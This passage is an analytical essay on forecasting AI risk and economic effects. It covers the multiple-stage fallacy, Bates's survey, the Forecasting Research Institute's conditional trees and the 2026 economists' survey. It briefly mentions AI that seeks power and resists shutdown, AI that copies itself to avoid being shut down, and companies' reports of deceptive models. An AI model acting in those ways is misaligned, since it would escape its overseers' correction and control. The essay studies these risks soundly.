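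The doubts about robots have held up much better. No war, law or pandemic has derailed AI so far, but there are still 17 years to go.

If algorithms, learning and running costs are treated as settled and the other seven numbers are kept, the total rises from 0.4% to 10.4%, just inside the judges' range. The remaining uncertainties all concern robots, factories, power stations and politics.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

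In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to explain how almost any event can be made to look improbable by splitting it into stages.

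He blamed three mistakes:

- People estimate a later stage without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have succeeded. A candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than anyone thought.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they count some stages as necessary when they aren't.
- They prefer middling numbers, so every extra stage pulls the product down. A sceptic may also be tempted to add stages.

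A low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says Silver's error was to imply that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at most a 50% chance of passing each remaining stage.

Small differences at each stage compound quickly. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had split the case for AI doom into five stages, points out that five stages at 90% each give 59%, while five at 80% give about a third. For the ten steps to transformative AGI, a total of 0.4% corresponds to an average of about 58% per step, and the judges' range of 10% to 45% corresponds to averages of about 79% to 92%. Many people would find it hard to say whether a vague event decades away has a 58% or an 80% chance, but using 80% instead of 58% at every step makes the total about 25 times higher.

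#### Were the estimates really conditional?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and said that any ten probabilities multiplied together are almost bound to give a low result. They defended their method by saying they had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The details of their estimates partly support this. They expected chip factories to grow much faster in a world on track for AGI than they would otherwise, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because governments would have more to fear.

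Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were less convincing on running costs. If researchers had the algorithms but the AI was still too expensive for most jobs, chip designers and AI companies could afford to use it first, and they would use it to bring the cost down. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this but were pessimistic, because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits. But those limits don't stop AI from finding more efficient software. This disagreement is about how technology develops, so calling their estimate a fallacy doesn't resolve it.

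The five derailment steps have a logical problem. If the algorithms, low running costs, robots, chips and power are all in place by 2043, then transformative AGI has more or less arrived, and a war can no longer prevent it. On that reading, the last five probabilities should be close to 100%, and the total is 1.1%. Alternatively, the first five probabilities could describe a world without derailments, and then it is right to multiply by the chance of avoiding them. According to a footnote, some steps might make more sense in another order. The first reading puts the total above the "less than 1%" in the paper's title, but the two totals differ by less than a factor of three, so the dispute with the judges is mainly about the technical steps.

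Yudkowsky also criticized a blogger, Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his numbers were conditional too. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and then fully revise one's picture of the world, and he took such predictions less seriously for that reason. But he defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he said it works much better than guessing the total. However, businesses can count how many people get past each stage, and nobody can do that for AI takeovers.

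#### Checking the product against a direct estimate

Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to difficulty and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale, which again gives about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass one of the premises, such as one caused by strategic agents that someone builds out of scientific curiosity. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

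A better test is to ask people for the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of their answers for each step. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk. The survey asked about six similar steps, but set no deadline and assumed that AGI would be invented. Respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the product of their average answers was 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

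The product was lower each time, as Yudkowsky's argument implies it would be. Part of the gap may come from combining different people's answers. If the same people give higher probabilities at every step, the average of their individual products will be higher than the product of the group's averages. The comparison also can't show which method is more accurate, and someone who estimates the total directly may overlook how many things have to happen.

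Listing steps can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose someone names ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 20% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Some of Carlsmith's critics think survival, not catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. One of them, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low and put his own figure above 77%. Neither way of listing the steps is neutral, so it makes sense to try both and find out why the answers differ.

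### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Bates was mainly interested in how uncertain people are about each probability. Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, but someone who says 40% may think that anything from 5% to 80% is reasonable. Bates therefore borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humans see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random, multiplies the six answers and repeats this 5,000 times.

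About 5% of the resulting products were 50% or higher. About half were below 3%, although the average answers multiply to 18.7%. A single low answer keeps a product low even if every other answer is 100%. Bates gave 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk. This is the geometric mean of the products, which gives much more weight to very small values than the ordinary mean does.

A small example with two premises shows what each figure means. Each premise has a probability of either 10% or 90%, nobody knows which, and the two are independent. This gives four equally likely cases:

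| | Second premise is 10% | Second premise is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First premise is 10% | 1% | 9% |
| First premise is 90% | 9% | 81% |

The risk is below 10% in three of the four cases, and the geometric mean is 9%. But the ordinary mean is 25%, and this is the chance of the bad outcome for someone who doesn't know which case is real.

Suppose the bad outcome would cost a government $100 million and a $20 million safeguard would prevent it. At 25%, the expected loss is $25 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. A minister who used 9% would turn it down. Over 100 unrelated decisions like this, that minister would save $2 billion on safeguards but should expect to lose $2.5 billion. The mean is the right number for someone who must act before finding out which case is real and wants to minimize the expected loss. By that standard, if one trusts the survey, decisions about safety spending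 should use the mean of about 19% rather than Bates's 1.6%.

The spread matters when the government has time to investigate before deciding. If it could learn which of the four cases was real, it would buy the safeguard only in the 81% case and accept the risk in the others. Its expected cost would fall from $20 million to $9.75 million, so the investigation would be worth up to $10.25 million. This supports Bates's main recommendation that funders spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

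As Bates acknowledges, the method breaks down when the answers are correlated. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain, but picking answers at random often combines that person's first answer with an optimist's second. In the small example, if the two probabilities were always both 10% or both 90%, the only possible products would be 1% and 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. It is also questionable to treat the answers of 42 people as representing the possible worlds. They disagree, so some are mistaken, and a larger survey of the same communities could repeat the same mistakes.

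Bates concluded that the most useful question to investigate is whether people could contain an AI that had already gained the means to do great damage. The self-described experts put the chance of disempowerment at that stage at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, and this gap accounted for nearly all of the difference between their overall estimates.

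## Conditional trees: finding the events that would change a forecast

Carlsmith and Bates started with a list of premises and asked how likely each one was. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, instead first asked people which future events would most change their forecasts, and then wrote questions about those events. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a first trial of it, on the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It defines extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

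A *conditional tree* is a diagram that starts from today's forecast of an outcome and branches at each event that would change it. To build the trees, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. A typical interview had four steps:

1. The participant estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100.
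2. The participant suggested events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the participant's own view.
3. The participant chose the best event and gave a new estimate of extinction, assuming that it happened.
4. They repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most with precise conditions. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of their lives. The resulting question can come out as yes in several ways. For example, it does if by 2030 AI systems have stopped at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or have cut off more than 10% of a country's people from parts of the internet for three months.

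Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help shorten the list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts with less time answered three or six questions each. Nobody had to estimate the chance of extinction if an event did *not* happen, because it follows from the other answers by the law of total probability.

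### Measuring how informative an event is

The institute's measure, the *value of information*, is the amount by which a forecaster can expect her uncertainty to fall once she learns whether the event happened. It measures uncertainty by entropy. For an outcome with probability r, this is

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

Entropy is 1 when r is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose an event has probability p, and the outcome has probability a if the event happens and b if it doesn't. Then

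value of information = H(r) − [p H(a) + (1 − p) H(b)]

McCaslin and colleagues divide this by H(r) to get the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. This lets them compare a forecaster who starts at 0.1% with one who starts at 20%.

A simpler measure replaces entropy with variance, which for a yes-or-no outcome is r(1 − r). The expected fall is then

r(1 − r) − [p a(1 − a) + (1 − p) b(1 − b)]

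Since r = pa + (1 − p)b, the measure simplifies to p(1 − p)d², where d is the gap between a and b.

Two invented events show how it works. In both cases the overall risk of a catastrophe is 10%.

| | Unlikely event | Likely event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 5% | 50% |
| Risk if it happens | 48% | 12% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 8% | 8% |
| p(1 − p)d² | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.40² = 0.0076 | 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.04² = 0.0004 |
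| Share of entropy removed | 7.9% | 0.7% |

The unlikely event is 19 times as informative by variance and about 11 times as informative by entropy. Its gap, d, is ten times as wide, which multiplies the variance result by 100 because the formula squares d, while its low probability divides that result by only about five. The interviewers' 10% rule would have excluded this event. They used the rule because experts tended to suggest dramatic and improbable events anyway, but a fixed minimum can discard the best question.

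### Which events ranked highest

The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table gives the average share of entropy that each answer would remove.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the world responds badly, by 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, bank accounts or other basics, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
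| Revenue from deep learning, the main method behind today's AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts conclude that small groups will be able to afford a pathogen that threatens extinction, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad test, by 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
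| Spending on AI is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

*Alignment* means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The experts learned most from questions about alignment, and the superforecasters from questions about concrete harm. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimates of extinction, but the superforecasters would lower theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

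The exact order of the questions means little, because no difference between two questions was statistically significant and the superforecasters' top two scores each came from a single answer. One superforecaster gave the 2030 lockout a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For this person, learning whether the lockout happened would remove 25% of the entropy but only about 5% of the variance. Entropy is much more sensitive to changes near zero, so the choice of measure matters a lot for people who think extinction is very unlikely. When the researchers resampled the superforecasters' answers, the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI had the most robust result.

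The researchers also had superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Two of the popular questions scored 0.00%: whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster, and whether AI could make a full-length film on request. A question about a legal limit on computing power in the United States before 2050 scored only 0.13%, perhaps because even a limit set by a city would count.

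This comparison favoured the interview questions. Most of them were chosen partly using the superforecasters' own quick ratings, while the researchers chose the comparison questions mainly for their popularity. People also follow a question because they care about the answer, whether or not it would tell them anything about extinction.

### Signals and causes

A tree could include events that were only evidence about extinction, and the interviewers didn't ask which events were causes. In the invented example, the unlikely event scores 0.0076 whether it causes the extra danger or only reveals a danger that already exists, but the difference would matter to a government that could prevent the event. If the event causes the danger, preventing it cuts the overall risk from 10% to 8%. If it only reveals the danger, preventing it leaves the risk at 10% and the government loses a warning.

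The pathogen question, for instance, depends on an expert panel's opinion. That opinion is a signal of the risk of disaster, but the cheap technology the panel is judging could cause one. Officials who pressed the panel to answer no would change the forecast without making anyone safer.

Many events provide evidence about an outcome and also affect its likelihood, and the two effects can point in opposite directions. Experts in the study thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" as without one. Such an incident would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments and companies into taking precautions.

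Careful wording can partly separate these effects. The expert who proposed the 2030 lockout had assumed that people would respond badly to it. The final question dropped this condition, so an incident that led to strict and effective laws would still count. The question about a million deaths kept a similar condition. It resolves yes only if experts judge that the world's response has cut the risk of a repeat by less than 10%. This condition probably helped the question reach the top of the superforecasters' list.

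A government can still use a signal to decide when to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tying plans to observable triggers. If AI began doing more than half of AI research, for example, planners would have to revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

### Would such events settle the disagreement?

An event can be informative to two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. If a warning shot doubled both groups' average estimates, the gap between them would grow from about 17 percentage points to 33.

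In another project, which it ran in April and May 2023 and published in March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had looked for events that would narrow the gap between the forecasts of people concerned about AI and those of sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed changes in their views to something other than the arguments they had heard.

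The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. A strong candidate was METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finding that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less.

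Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects would change few minds. Both groups already expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years were similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Events before 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement about what powerful AI will do over the following decades or centuries.

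METR (2025) later worked with the institute on a pilot study of one such consequence, what would happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to explore such disagreements, by putting one's own probabilities into someone else's tree and seeing how the result changes.

### What has come due

Only one of the 75 questions has a 2026 date. It asks whether at least two of three things will have happened, one of which is that three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use. It wasn't on the shorter list, so its answer can't test any of the more careful forecasts. All the questions in the table above run until 2030 or later.

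Some 2030 questions can resolve as yes early, and one about deceptive AI arguably has. Superforecasters gave it a 32% chance on average, and experts gave it 66%. The expert who proposed it had imagined an AI doing something harmful after release and an investigation finding that this was no accident. But under the final wording, a public report by a leading AI company that one of its best models behaved deceptively also counts. Companies have since published such findings from tests of their own models. A test result is much weaker evidence of danger than the incident the expert described, and few forecasters should therefore change their forecasts by as much as they had planned.

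In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that AI had already crossed a threshold that most of the study's biosecurity experts hadn't expected it to reach before 2030. The 46 experts and 22 forecasters in the study thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. The experts underestimated AI progress, but the early crossing doesn't test whether they were right about the added risk.

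### How far to trust the numbers

The forecasts in the conditional trees study come from eight superforecasters and eleven experts. All the superforecasters were sceptical and nearly all the experts were worried, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of prior opinion. The answers were also unstable. For questions due by 2030, the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings, collected two months apart, were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In a later survey about combinations of events, two of the seven participants had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. News about AI or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

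Conditional estimates are also hard to make. Some participants at first gave answers that implied a higher chance of the event and extinction together than of extinction alone, which is impossible. Nobody will ever be able to test the estimates for whichever branch doesn't happen.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, questions the use of single probabilities here. Suppose one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and CSET would have analysts report both ends. The measure p(1 − p)d² does not reflect the width of such a range.

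*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures real changes of opinion instead of predicted ones. Eight AI models proposed informative events for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, and the study compared the market's price in the 24 hours before and after each event was settled. It too has data on only one branch per event, so it averages over many. Even the three best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, which suggests that informative events are hard to find even for questions that markets settle within months.

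Prediction markets are a poor guide to extinction because nobody could collect the winnings, but Metaculus doesn't rely on bets. Its *Conditional Trees* (2024) has public questions, open until 2100, on extinction and four of the study's leading indicators. Researchers could check how far the extinction forecast moves when each indicator is settled, although they would have only four cases to learn from.

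## The 2026 economists' survey: agreement on AI, disagreement on its effects

Economic forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because official statistics will show in 2030 how fast the American economy has grown. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public for economic forecasts. Respondents estimated the chance of three scenarios of AI progress, then forecast the economy both on their overall view of the future and assuming each scenario in turn. Readers can therefore tell disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects.

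The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little.

### Three scenarios for 2030

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
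| Freelance programming | AI can do half of the jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve things like solar cells | Years of research shrink to months or days and yield game-changing technologies |
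| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | None can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | They also go off-road and are far safer than human drivers |

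The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and the computing costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, compared with the economists' 61.4%. The groups' averages are therefore similar, but people within each group disagree. The middle half of the economists ranged from 17% to 60% on the slow scenario.

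Each percentage is the respondents' estimate of the chance that a scenario would get the most votes if a panel of experts chose the best-fitting one at the end of 2030. An earlier survey, part of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, LEAP, had asked what share of such a panel would choose each scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP. The two questions can have very different answers. Someone who expects 60% of the votes to go to the moderate scenario should be nearly certain that it will win. A commenter on the announcement *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported vote shares as if they were probabilities, and the institute corrected its wording.

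Karger and colleagues asked respondents for probabilities after showing them the earlier vote shares of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%. The economists' 47.4% for moderate progress is so close to the 47.9% they had just seen that the earlier figure may have influenced their answers.

### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

The table gives each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century. For comparison, the US economy had recently grown by about 2.4% a year, and in January 2025, 62.6% of adults were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one.

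| | Growth a year, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

With rapid progress, the economists expect an extra percentage point of growth a year, which implies an economy 25% larger in 2050 than on their overall forecast. But the resulting growth rate of 3.5% is close to that of the post-war boom, and far below the 30% a year that some economists have discussed or the 50% in *AI 2040*.

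The effect on work is larger. With slow progress, economists expect 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. With rapid progress, they expect 55.0%. Among today's 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people. Unemployment would still be only 6%, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Karger and colleagues note that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress may differ in other ways too, so AI may not cause the whole gap.

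Economists were also much less sure about growth in the rapid-progress scenario. For 2045–2049, they typically gave an 80% chance that growth would fall between 1.0% and 7.0%, a range from near-stagnation to a boom without precedent in modern America.

The public and the economists made similar growth forecasts but favoured different policies. A federal job guarantee had the support of 57.1% of the public, compared with 13.7% of economists. The economists thought the guarantee would bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies in the survey, but most of them preferred to pay for retraining.

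### Splitting the variance

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the *variance* of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into parts. They had asked for a full range of outcomes only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios.

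Imagine drawing a growth figure at random. First draw a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. Then draw a forecaster, favouring those who think that scenario likely, and finally draw a number from that forecaster's range for the scenario. If Y is the growth figure, R is the scenario and I is the forecaster, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

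The first term is each person's own uncertainty once the scenario is known. The second is how much people's expectations differ within the same scenario. The third is how much average growth differs between scenarios.

With two scenarios, the third term equals p(1 − p)d², the formula that measures how informative an event is in a conditional tree. Here p is the average probability of rapid progress, and d is the gap between average growth with and without it. If pᵢ is one person's probability, the term splits again:

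p(1 − p)d² = d² × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + d² × variance of pᵢ

The first part comes from people being unsure which scenario will happen, and the second from their disagreeing about it.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8.0% with it and 2.0% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6.0% and 2.4%. Their average probability is 25%. Because the first forecaster thinks rapid progress is four times as likely, that forecast gets four times the weight in the rapid scenario. Average growth is therefore 7.6% in that scenario and 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. The third term, the variance between scenarios, is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39, which is 89% of the total variance of 6.05.

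The economists' real forecasts gave almost the opposite result:

| Source of variance | Invented pair | Economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

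Cunningham's claim concerns the two rows on disagreement. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress for 0.3%, so on these figures he is wrong about economists. But both are small compared with the 78.7% that comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, so most of the variance would remain even if all the economists held the same views.

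Forecasters disagree more about dates further in the future. For labour-force participation in 2050, differences within a scenario make up 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts. Across LEAP's wider range of questions, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the variance.

### Why the scenarios' share is so small

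The last two rows' combined share of 5.2% depends on d, which is itself a belief about consequences. The small share therefore doesn't show that the pace of AI hardly matters to the economy. The published variance and a 14% chance of rapid progress imply that d is only about 0.97 percentage points. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, and nothing else had changed, the scenarios' share would have been about 85%.

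Cunningham could hardly have won with a gap of one point. The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%, so they would have disagreed most if 14% of them had been certain of it and the other 86% certain that it wouldn't happen. Even then, disagreement about the scenario would have made up the whole 5.2%, which is still well short of 16.1%.

Timing partly explains the small gap. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, while the growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so most of that growth would come before AI reached the level described. But timing isn't the whole explanation, because the scenarios' share is almost the same for 2045 to 2049, when companies would have had at least fourteen years to put such AI to use.

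Using broad scenarios also lowers the share. Among the AI scenarios, the economists disagreed most about slow progress, but merging the slow and moderate scenarios moves any effect of that disagreement into the rows for variance *within* a scenario. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Treating these medians as averages and keeping the three scenarios separate raises the share from about 5% to about 8.5%.

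The rapid scenario is also broad because it has no upper limit. Suppose two economists agree on how much growth each advance in AI would bring, but one pictures AI that barely qualifies for the scenario and the other pictures AI far beyond the best human experts. Their growth forecasts will differ, and the method will classify this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it is large, because respondents who departed from the scenario's wording mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

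That answer is fairly convincing for 2030. It is weaker for 2050, because the scenarios don't specify how AI develops after 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress until then may expect very different AI by 2050. Some of the apparent disagreement about the long-run economy is therefore probably disagreement about AI after 2030.

Cunningham may also be right about the public debate, which includes people with stronger views than this sample had. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but he is considering only the AI he thinks is realistic in the near term. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which growth explodes, and those models assume that AI can automate both production and research. All three could accept each other's economics, because they are considering AI with different capabilities.

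### Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50%

Suppose new evidence persuaded the economists that rapid progress was 50% likely, and they kept their views about its effects. Their median forecasts for growth in 2045–2049 were 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate and 3.5% after rapid. Weighting these by the original probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6% a year

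With rapid progress at 50% and the other two scenarios reduced in proportion, the result is

0.224 × 2.0 + 0.276 × 2.8 + 0.500 × 3.5 = 3.0% a year

So a very large change of mind about AI adds about 0.4 points to the growth forecast.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because it averages medians. Suppose growth is certain to be 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. The median forecast is 2% when rapid progress has a 14% or 49% chance, but 10% when the chance is 51%. The mean rises smoothly across those three probabilities, from 3.1% to 5.9% to 6.1%. Using a group's median adds another complication, because the economist with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the next. The published variance allows a check with means, which also gives a small effect. It implies a gap of about 1.4 points for 2045–2049, so adding 36 points to the probability would raise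 mean growth by about 0.5 points.

Changing the consequence would move the average forecast about ten times as much. If the economists kept the probability of rapid progress at 14% but came to believe that it would bring growth of 30% a year, their average forecast would rise by 0.14 × (30 − 3.5), or 3.7 points. Their median might barely move, so a median of 2.5% doesn't by itself rule out a belief in a 14% chance of explosive growth. Their other answers do rule it out, because someone with that belief would expect the top tenth of outcomes to start at around 30% growth, and the typical economist expected it to start at 5.0%.

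A second survey comes close to testing this. In February 2026 LEAP put a shorter version of the questions to its own panel, whose median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both surveys. For 2045–2049 the LEAP economists forecast 3.0%, half a point more than in the main survey, but their forecasts for every scenario, including the slow one, were also about half a point higher. The two surveys reached different people, but the higher chance of rapid progress seems to explain little of the higher growth forecast.

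### Why capable AI might change little

According to Karger and colleagues, the economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption of AI. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Other explanations included shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be adopted slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually. They distinguish between better AI methods, products built with those methods, and people's use of the products. A new model can appear overnight, but hospitals, courts and companies change only as fast as their staff, rules and budgets allow, and they move most cautiously where mistakes are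 dangerous.

Even quick adoption can have limited effects if a necessary step stays slow. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for design and seven for trials and approval. If AI cuts the design work to a month, that stage becomes 36 times faster, but the drug still takes a little over seven years, so the whole process is only 1.4 times faster.

Science may already look a bit like this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists went back to clarify, check or revise the AI's work after about a third of their requests. Still, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Chat messages also show how people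 use an assistant, but provide little evidence of what AI agents could do running a project alone.

The reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would work on the bottlenecks too. It could design shorter trials, find patients faster and run the factories that make the test doses. If trials and approval fell from seven years to two, the drug would take about two years in all, nearly five times faster than before. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, so people had to do it, and that took decades. The AI in the rapid scenario can manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and its robots can do every kind of work in an advanced factory. Companies that were slow to use it would face rivals that used it for everything.

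This reply is strong against the historical analogies, because none of the earlier technologies could organise its own adoption, but it is weaker against bottlenecks that people want, such as the zoning rules in Caplan's objection to Hanson. A medicines regulator, for example, may insist on watching patients for five years however capable the applicant is. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, put the chance of such growth by 2100 at only about 50%, even if AI can broadly replace human labour.

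The economists' forecasts for rapid progress still look too confident. Growth could be about 3.5%, as they expect, but a typical upper estimate of 7% leaves little room for a world in which AI and robots can do nearly all the work and governments let them. Karger and colleagues suggest that their survey may have contributed, because it prominently displayed past growth rates beside each question.

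### The scenarios and AI in December 2026

Less than a year after the survey closed, AI already matches different scenarios in different rows of the scenario table. In programming, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is beyond the slow scenario and partway to the moderate one. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real faults in published software, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Such tests have more clearly defined goals than most freelance work, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that AI can do almost every five-day job.

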